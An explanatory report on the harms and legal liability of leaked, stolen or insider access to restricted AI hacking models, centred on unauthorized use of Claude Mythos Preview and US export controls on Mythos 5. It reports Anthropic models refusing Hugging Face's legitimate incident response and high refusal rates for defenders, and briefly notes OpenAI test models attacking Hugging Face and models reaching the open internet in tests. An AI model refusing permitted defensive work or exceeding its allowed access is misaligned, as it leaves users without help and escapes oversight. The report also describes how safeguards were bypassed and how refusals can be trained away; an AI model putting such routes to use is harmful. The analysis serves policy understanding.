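# Leaked, stolen or insider access to a restricted AI model: the damage and who answers for it

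## What can be taken from an AI developer, and what it lets the taker do

An AI model that answers questions and writes software is stored as a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, which the developer produces through long training on expensive computers. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model without the developer. Ordinary users send requests over the internet to machines that the developer or a partner company runs, and they get answers back without having access to the file.

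A *restricted model* is one that its developer gives only to selected users because of the harm others could do with it. In 2026 the usual concern was hacking. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) described developers as reluctant to release their own tools because of the havoc those tools could cause. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, under Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a comparable programme, Daybreak, for people who defend computer systems.

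An outsider may steal a restricted AI model, someone may leak it, or an *insider* (an employee, contractor or partner) may misuse access given for work. Both the damage and who has to answer for it depend largely on what got out.

### What the restrictions hold back

Some of the best public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models. AISI built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16.

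AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested a month later, completed the 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. Some of that rise could be luck, because each version had only ten attempts. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network that no earlier model had got through, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April.

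These networks are easy targets because they are small and undefended, the model starts with a way in, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from the April runs that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it network access, but AISI could not tell from the tests whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text used to measure a model's work), and performance was still improving at the cap, so an attacker with a larger computing budget would probably do somewhat better than the published figures.

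OpenAI draws its line differently, selling GPT-6 Astra widely but holding back the model's most advanced hacking features. Under OpenAI's internal safety policy, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human involved. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) names Astra as the company's first model at that level. In OpenAI's tests, which outsiders would have to take largely on trust, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

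OpenAI first let only a small group of testers use GPT-6 Astra for advanced security work. The group included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name, Forlini reported for Fortune in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026). The general release began two days later. It went first to organizations in Daybreak, then to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These wider groups got help with defensive tasks such as checking code for weaknesses, but OpenAI blocked the model from writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

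On 5 November OpenAI announced a more specialized model, also rated Critical (*GPT‑6 Cyber*, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that selected customers would get it first, and that every approved customer of Daybreak's most permissive tier would get it within weeks. Each expansion of access adds people whose accounts someone could steal or who could misuse the model themselves.

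### Four things that can get out

| What gets out | Can the developer cut it off? | Does the developer still see the use? | Do its safeguards still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a running model | Yes, once it notices | Yes, in its own or a partner's records | Yes, at whatever level the account had |
| The weights | No | No | Only refusals trained into the model, which the holder can try to train away |
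| Technical secrets | No | No | No |
| The model's answers | Future answers only | The collecting, but not what follows | They filter the answers, but do not govern later use |

*Unauthorized access* means that someone uses a model without permission while it still runs on the developer's or a partner's computers. The developer can close the account, but keeping the wrong person out is harder. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and signed legal statements. From September, OpenAI also required individual members to log in with a physical security key. Most of these controls establish who someone is, which an insider has already done. Stopping an insider therefore relies mainly on monitoring, which helps only if someone reads the records in time. In July 2026, OpenAI's own test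 models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Forlini notes that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later.

An intruder also gets the account's settings. Daybreak has two tiers. Blue removes the screening software that OpenAI runs around its general models, and Red supplies models that OpenAI has trained specifically for hacking work. A stolen Red login is therefore far more useful to an attacker than a stolen ordinary one, though the developer can cancel either in the same way. An attacker with an ordinary account has to word requests to get past the safeguards. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one in twelve, though the screening software would presumably catch some of those.

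When the *weights* are taken, the developer loses all of this. OpenAI describes its protection against misuse as layered: refusals trained into the model, separate programs that screen for abuse as it happens, and later detection of suspicious users. Only the refusals are part of the weights. In August, OpenAI published figures for another purpose that bear on how well those refusals would protect a stolen model. It gave several models a set of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard on and 2.0% under Blue, with the outside screening removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is the same model after further training, completed 95.0%.

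In that test, nearly all of the blocking came from trained refusals, and further training removed nearly all of those refusals. OpenAI had its own staff, data and machines for the job, and a thief would need some version of each. The thief would also need enough specialized chips to run the model, which rules out many ordinary criminals but very few governments. Still, retraining a finished model to refuse less takes much less work than building one, so it would be unwise to rely on refusals for long once a capable group has the file.

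OpenAI applies different safeguards to Astra's public and restricted uses, but nothing in its account suggests that the chosen testers use a different set of weights. A copy of the weights behind the public product would therefore probably include the withheld hacking ability, so physical and digital protection matters even for a model on general sale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions stricter isolation of its systems and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model. RAND, an American research institute, grades such defences from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop the strongest states.

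*Technical secrets* are the training methods, code, data and design choices used to build the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) names code and data alongside weights as components that developers need to protect. Someone who takes a training method can build a model sooner, but still needs chips, staff and months of work. The developer can't stop them by cutting off access. If they succeed, they choose the new model's safeguards and may include none. An employee can carry some of these secrets in memory, where encryption can't protect them.

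A model's *answers* are the least obvious thing to steal, since the model is meant to give them out. They are useful to a copyist mainly for distillation, which means training another model on a stronger one's answers to copy part of its ability. CNA reported in November that OpenAI was seeing groups attempt this. The developer can watch for and close accounts that collect answers in bulk, but it cannot take back the answers they already have. Its safeguards help somewhat, because a copyist who gets only refusals to exploit-writing requests has little material for training a model in that skill.

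Some of a model's outputs are dangerous even if no one copies the model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped its researchers produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Anyone who obtained those exploits before the fixes were released would have a set of hacking tools without needing access to the model.

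### Four kinds of damage

The *developer* loses exclusive use of something it spent heavily to make. OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical revenue stream, according to Forlini, and a competitor with a copy of the model would reduce those sales. An incident also delays the developer's work. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and released Astra several weeks late because of the Hugging Face affair, even though nobody stole a model. A developer that had lost its weights would have at least as much to investigate and rebuild.

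For *victims of attacks*, the damage from a theft depends on *added capability*, meaning what the stolen model let the attacker do beyond what the tools already available to that attacker allow. If a criminal breaks into a hospital with a stolen model but could have done it just as easily with a model on general sale, the theft added little, however bad the break-in was. Added capability shrinks with time, because a stolen copy does not improve unless the thief can improve it, while other models overtake it and defenders repair the flaws it can find. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first score within weeks. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks leading models complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and both of those models then beat the trend. A great deal of harm can still happen before other models catch up, so any estimate of the damage depends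 on how long ago the theft happened. AISI's caveat about undefended networks matters just as much, because a score of 6 in 10 cannot be converted into a number of victims.

*Lawful users* suffer when a developer or a government responds by withdrawing the model or tightening its safeguards. They are easy to overlook because no attacker harms them directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives some examples. NATO used up to 300 billion tokens a month. The EU's cybersecurity agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use. Poland's national response team found six in a manufacturer's network equipment and confirmed that the repairs stopped attacks it had already observed. OpenAI chose these success stories to present, but the repairs are real, and a suspension would have delayed such work.

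Over-cautious safeguards cause a milder version of the same loss. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Hugging Face said that Anthropic's models refused to help it respond during the July attack, and that it turned to an open-source Chinese model.

Damage to *national security* may involve no identifiable attack. A foreign government that copies a restricted model can use it for espionage or to catch up, and has strong reasons to keep the copying secret. Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the field's top priority. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and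 could gain from several of the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for that bias. The ranking is decent evidence of what informed people fear, but it does not measure a loss, and a loss of this kind is very hard to express as a sum that a court could award.

### The legal terms

A developer whose model a criminal steals and uses is in roughly the same position as a woman who leaves her car outside a shop with the key in it, and whose car a thief then drives into a cyclist. The thief is liable but has no money, so the cyclist seeks compensation from the owner. The one large difference is that a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and any number of people can then run copies at once.

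The cyclist must first show that the owner owed him a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in his position. If she did, and her carelessness with the key caused his injury, she is liable in *negligence*. She would naturally argue that the theft was a *superseding cause*, a later act, such as someone else's crime, that breaks the legal link between a careless party and the harm. The outcome depends largely on whether she could have foreseen the theft and the reckless driving, and American courts have decided stolen-car cases both ways.

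*Strict liability* is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Under such a rule, the owner would pay even if she had locked the car and taken the key. Strict liability does not generally apply to car owners. It is limited to a few categories, and the standard example is unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

Suppose a car-park attendant also carelessly waved the thief through the gate. Where *joint and several liability* applies, the cyclist may collect his whole loss from any one of the parties at fault, and whoever pays has to pursue the others for their shares. If the thief has no money, his share falls on the solvent defendants where this rule applies, and on the cyclist where it doesn't.

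*Public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Suppose a rental company regularly left hundreds of cars unlocked with their keys inside, and joyriders made the town's streets unsafe. The state might sue the company for public nuisance to make it stop, without waiting for a particular cyclist to sue.

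## Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because the model had found and exploited serious software flaws in the company's own tests. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, reports that the model found thousands of these flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance and wrote attacks that exploited many of them.

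Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted the people who maintain important software to start repairing it first. It said that before selling models that strong to everyone, it would need safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers.

### Who was supposed to have the model

Eleven outside organizations joined Project Glasswing at its launch: the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were all to use the model for defence, including finding flaws in their own and open-source code and running trial attacks on their own systems. They were also to share what they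 learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Partners faced few restrictions once they had access. The page *Project Glasswing*, a third party's summary of the technical report Anthropic published with the model, describes automatic classifiers that monitored partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block anything. Anthropic was therefore relying on having chosen partners who would not misuse the model.

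The published list left out the outside vendors who also had access to Anthropic's unreleased work. Anthropic uses a small number of these vendors to help develop its models, according to *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, an AFP report in Daily Sabah. The unauthorized access seems to have come through one of them.

### How the group got in

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who stayed anonymous for fear of reprisals.

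Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reprints more of the story. The forum was a Discord channel whose members looked for information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's source had evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor for another company, which had given the source permission to use some of those models and the related software. According to the source, the group combined that access with an educated guess about where Mythos was, based on how Anthropic had set up earlier models.

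The source said the details behind the guess had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes that breach to the hacking group Lapsus$, which got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that other hackers had already compromised. The thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including personal information about Mercor's recruits. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Lapsus$ was after Mythos.

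The source backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day, but much weaker evidence of when the group first got in, how many people used the model or what they asked it to do. The source also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

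Anthropic confirmed less than many headlines implied. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Neither Anthropic nor Bloomberg named the vendor.

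Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group still had access when Bloomberg published. If so, the access lasted at least two weeks. The group had access to the running model, but nobody has claimed that it copied the weights, so "leaked" is the wrong word. Neither Anthropic nor the vendor has said publicly when it cut off the group's access.

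### Whether the use was harmless

The source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. The source said its members had run no cybersecurity prompts and had kept to tasks such as building simple websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* pointed out that believing this account means taking the group at its word. The source is also the contractor whose access the group used, and so had the most to lose by giving a different answer.

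The timing matters because GPT-5.5 had not yet matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. Access to Mythos during those two weeks would have added about as much to a criminal's capabilities as it ever could. No victim has come forward, and no investigator has publicly linked an attack to the group. That is mildly reassuring, but a victim usually could not tell which model an attacker had used.

The best evidence would be the logs of what users asked and what the model answered. Anthropic probably has or had them if the vendor's environment sent its requests to Anthropic's machines. In *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026), the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik says that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models. The vendor may also have records showing which account logged in, when and from where. If the classifiers that monitored Glasswing partners also covered the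 vendor, a hacking request should have triggered an alert.

*Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later model, says that Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Anthropic has not said how long it kept this vendor's data in April. If it was also 30 days, the records of 7 April would have expired on 7 May, 16 days after Bloomberg's report, and Anthropic would have had time to save everything. If Anthropic had agreed not to keep the vendor's data, the prompts may have been gone before anyone looked for them.

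Even a complete set of logs would be hard to interpret. The contractor's job was to evaluate Anthropic's models, which may well have included testing their hacking ability, so a hacking prompt on that account could have been legitimate work. A request to check code for mistakes looks the same whether the user means to repair the code or attack it. Investigators would want to compare the logs with the contractor's assignments and with the group's Discord messages, which prosecutors could seek with a warrant.

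Anthropic can search records on this scale. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later review in which the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet. Outsiders may have trouble getting such records, though. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complains that the company did not release the logs he had requested about incidents it disclosed in July. Those were different incidents, but his complaint suggests that anyone who wanted to check the Discord group's story would need a court order or Anthropic's cooperation.

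Customers, rather than Anthropic, may soon hold some of this evidence. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new system that monitors for misuse automatically while Anthropic retains no data and the prompts and answers stay on the customer's computers. Companies with confidential code have good reasons to want this, but if a similar incident happened at a customer using the system, the company that may have been careless would hold the main record.

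### Inevitable or avoidable

David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people probably had access even though only about 40 companies were on the list, and that each addition made it more likely that someone would let the wrong person in. Even a small risk per person adds up. If 3,000 people have access and each has a one in a thousand chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 95%.

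Lindner went further and said, without offering evidence, that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. A capable government would have had better means than the group did, but that does not show that it used them. The same distinction applied when suspicions of foreign access to a later model, Mythos 5, led to a US government order in June.

Hart took the opposite view, arguing that Anthropic could have changed the location pattern or checked who could reach the model, since guessing a location from a known pattern is a standard technique and people already knew about the Mercor breach when Anthropic launched Mythos. Olejnik called the failure "entirely imaginable" and said the security industry had been dealing with such failures for 20 years. Hart also thought Anthropic should have noticed strangers using a model that so few people were allowed to use, but a reporter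 uncovered them instead. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Hart that no company is ever completely secure, though she called the episode a humiliation for Anthropic.

The Next Web put more of the blame on the vendor, describing the incident as a failure of the vendor's security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model. It is hard to say who should have set the permissions on the contractor's account without knowing how the two companies had divided the work. If the account's user could open Mythos just by knowing where to look, somebody had given the account too much access.

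Both readings can be partly right, because they answer different questions. Lindner's numbers make it likely that someone among thousands will try, but they don't explain why the attempt worked on the first day or went unnoticed for two weeks. His numbers also cover only the Glasswing companies, while the reported route ran through an evaluation contractor, so having more or fewer Glasswing partners would not have affected it. The public evidence better supports the reading that the incident was avoidable, at least for how long the access lasted.

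Anthropic expanded the programme after the April incident. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, it announced that it was adding about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so. Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not say whether the April incident prompted that condition or whether the first partners had faced a similar one. By 2 June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

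### Who could answer for it

As far as is publicly known, nobody has answered for the unauthorized access. The day after Bloomberg's story, Jungco wrote in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the investigation was ongoing and its full scope unclear, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a conclusion since. No prosecutor has announced charges, no lawsuit over the access has come to light, and no company has said that it dismissed anyone. A private settlement, a quiet dismissal or a sealed charge remains possible.

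**The contractor.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it *without authorization* or by *exceeding authorized access*. The second offence means using a valid login to get information that the user is not entitled to obtain, and the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login allowed the search, but department policy forbade searches for private purposes. The court ruled six to three that he had not broken the act. A person with a valid login exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of the computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and a bad motive makes no difference.

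The contractor's criminal liability under the act depends on whether Mythos was off limits to that account, not on whether the contractor used it for work or play. If the vendor had assigned the contractor to evaluate Mythos, the contractor's own use was probably not a crime under the act, however badly it broke the contract. If the account was meant only for other models, prosecutors would argue that the contractor had entered a forbidden area. The defence would reply that the system let the account in, and that leaving an address undisclosed does not block access to it. The court expressly left open whether a limit written only in a contract or policy can make an area off limits. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, prosecutors should bring such charges only where code or configuration marks the boundary, so the case could depend on the vendor's settings.

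The other members of the Discord group are in a worse position than the contractor, because neither Anthropic nor the vendor had given them a login. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), former employees of a recruitment firm had got into its database with a password that a current employee willingly gave them. The federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic is based, held that they had acted without authorization, because permission has to come from whoever controls the computer. By the same reasoning, the contractor could not give the rest of the group permission to use the model. The contractor could also be liable for helping them, even if a court found nothing wrong with the contractor's own use. The admission that they kept to harmless tasks to avoid detection would hurt all of them, because it suggests they knew they weren't allowed to use the model.

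A first offence of this kind is usually a misdemeanour. It becomes a felony if the offender acted for profit or to further another crime or tort, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. At the price Anthropic set for partners, $5,000 buys 40 million tokens of output. A small group could use that many in two weeks of heavy programming, but might easily use fewer. It is unclear whether a court would value the output at that price.

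**What counts as loss.** Anthropic or the vendor could also sue under the act, usually by showing a *loss* of at least $5,000 within a year. The act defines loss as the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring systems, plus lost revenue or other costs that follow from an interruption of service. A company that has had to investigate could easily meet the threshold, since a few engineers' time would cost $5,000 within days. But the definition leaves out most of the harm the incident may have done to Anthropic. The Next Web noted that the company was then suing the US Defense Department for designating it a supply-chain risk, and that the breach weakened its claim to control its models well. The act does not count that kind of embarrassment, or the model's lost exclusivity, as loss. A civil claim generally has to be filed within two years, which gives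 Anthropic until about April 2028. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges.

The act requires intentional access, so it does not cover people who were merely careless. The companies would have to answer under their contracts or negligence law.

The vendor's contract with Anthropic presumably covers security and staff supervision, and may determine who pays after a breach, but the terms are not public. Anthropic's most promising claim is against the vendor, which is more likely than a Discord user to have money or insurance. Anthropic may still prefer to settle quietly with a company whose work it needs.

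The group used data stolen from Mercor to work out where to look, but got in through the contractor's access. Mercor could argue that this later misuse broke the causal link between its own failings and the use of Mythos. Anthropic would answer that attackers routinely use stolen technical details to find their next target. Tom's Hardware reports that Mercor already faces several class actions over the breach and that Meta has paused its contracts with the company. Those lawsuits concern the personal information of Mercor's recruits, not Mythos.

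**Anthropic.** For now nobody has an obvious negligence claim against the developer, because negligence requires an injury and nobody has shown one. State laws on reporting AI incidents are a separate matter. If a hospital or a bank later proved that the group had attacked it with Mythos, its lawyers would start with the announcement of 7 April, in which Anthropic warned that abilities like those of Mythos could have severe consequences in the wrong hands. That warning and the Mercor breach, which was known before the launch, would make it very difficult for Anthropic to argue that it could not have foreseen either the intrusion or the harm. The plaintiff would still have to prove that Anthropic owed it a duty of care, and it would need the logs to prove that the attack would have failed without Mythos.

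## Suspected foreign access to Mythos 5 and the US order of June 2026

The Discord group's use of Mythos Preview led to no public penalty. Two months later, a reported suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos contributed to a far harsher response, in which every customer lost access to Anthropic's two strongest models.

### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

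At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company now needed an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for all customers.

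Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June he wrote that neither model still needed a licence, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, after about 18 days.

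According to DW, Lutnick tied the reversal to promises from Anthropic, including one to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused trouble. Anthropic also published four commitments of its own. It would let the government test powerful models and their safeguards before release, report serious bypasses and misuse quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. None of these commitments covers screening foreign partners.

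### The bypass that Amazon reported

Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, with about $13 billion in the company, according to a Tom's Hardware article copied by SoylentNews. So it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

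Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. It reports that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the reported bypass gave an attacker almost no added capability. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so the results don't rule out that someone could have taken the technique further. About 100 security professionals supported Anthropic in an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. They argued that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

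Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

### The suspected Chinese access

The other reported reason for the order came out a day later. One person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026) that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, published by Semafor, he wrote that it was unclear which organization had used the model, how it had gained access and how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access when it discussed the bypass and the export controls with the company.

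Fortune (2026) wrote that, according to Semafor, the US government suspected the group had already used the bypass Amazon discovered. Fortune added that the evidence for this suspicion was unclear. But Semafor's updated article doesn't connect the group with the bypass.

The Washington Post then published a more specific account, citing two anonymous White House officials. According to Gizmodo's summary, Anthropic showed the administration a list of 111 organizations it planned to add to Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that, by this account, the administration had been considering export controls for weeks before it sent the letter.

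WIRED identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, in *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*. SK Telecom announced on 4 June that it had joined Glasswing. According to WIRED's sources, the White House asked Anthropic soon afterwards to revoke SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. At that point nobody in government had threatened export controls.

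SK Telecom denied any ties to China and said the anonymous claims lacked verified facts. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각* reported that South Korea's two other big operators, KT and LG Uplus, said they had never had access to Mythos. That leaves SK Telecom as the only one of the three that fits the Post's description.

The company itself does little business in China. WIRED found that it earned about $1.9 million there in 2024 and employed seven people. It sold its stake of about 6.6% in China Unicom, a state-owned operator, in 2009, and now has an interest of roughly $17 million in an old joint venture with China Unicom. The wider SK Group does much more business in China, particularly in semiconductors. But SK hynix, the group's chip maker, also received Mythos access in June, and WIRED mentions no demand to revoke it. If the concern was the group's business in China,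 SK hynix would seem the more obvious worry.

These reports describe a suspicion about SK Telecom's connections. They don't claim that anyone at the company gave a Chinese organization its login or the model's answers. Semafor's "China-linked group" may have been SK Telecom itself, an authorized customer, in which case no unauthorized access took place. That would fit the timing and vagueness of the first report, but nobody quoted in either article confirms it.

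The dates also make it unclear which model was involved. SK Telecom joined Glasswing five days before Anthropic released Mythos 5, so it must have started with Mythos Preview. It may have lost access before that release. Semafor refers only to "Mythos", launched in April.

A person close to Anthropic told WIRED that the company treated SK Telecom's access and the Amazon report as separate matters, and that Lutnick's letter mentioned neither SK Telecom nor China. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick had cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both accounts may be accurate, because the regulation Lutnick invoked covers a fixed set of countries that includes China and Russia. Even if the letter did name China, citing a risk is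 not the same as alleging that a particular group had gained access.

Later official accounts left the question open. Anthropic's account of 30 June attributes the order to the Amazon report alone. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). That describes a risk of future spread, and the report of his testimony mentions no Chinese user. Anthropic had opened an office in Seoul on 17 June and named SK Telecom among its local partners, which suggests that it did not believe the allegation, or at least was unwilling to end the relationship over it. SK Telecom had invested in Anthropic several times, including $100 million in 2023.

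### When using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department regularly sends such letters to semiconductor companies about particular Chinese buyers, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), published in the law and policy journal Just Security. The article called the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national. It also objected to the secrecy, which left other developers unsure whether their models might face similar orders.

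Sending a controlled model's weights to a computer in another country would be an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. Giving a Canadian engineer in California access to a controlled model's weights is therefore probably an export to Canada. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

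A customer who types in a question receives much less than that engineer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the customer sees only the answer, not the model's weights, design or source code. When the Commerce Department revised its rules in 2016, it said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Mayer Brown adds that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

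The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation. If someone can reproduce part of a model's ability from its answers, then giving those answers to a foreigner arguably releases part of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. The possibility of laborious copying has therefore not been enough to trigger those rules in the past.

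Another argument, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a single answer from a model could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, since the customer plainly receives the answer. But it would support a narrower order than Lutnick's, which covered the models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

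The legal grounds were also narrower than the order. One was the regulation on military intelligence in particular countries, but the licence requirement covered Canadians and South Koreans as well as Russians. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. The other legal ground was a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice steps attached to that power. Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not carried out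 a review and said that "is informed" letters did not need one, which only partly answers the question about the emerging-technology power.

The objections look stronger than the department's theory, at least for customers who only exchanged text with the model. The theory is more convincing for foreign employees who could access the weights.

### If a licensed partner passes access on

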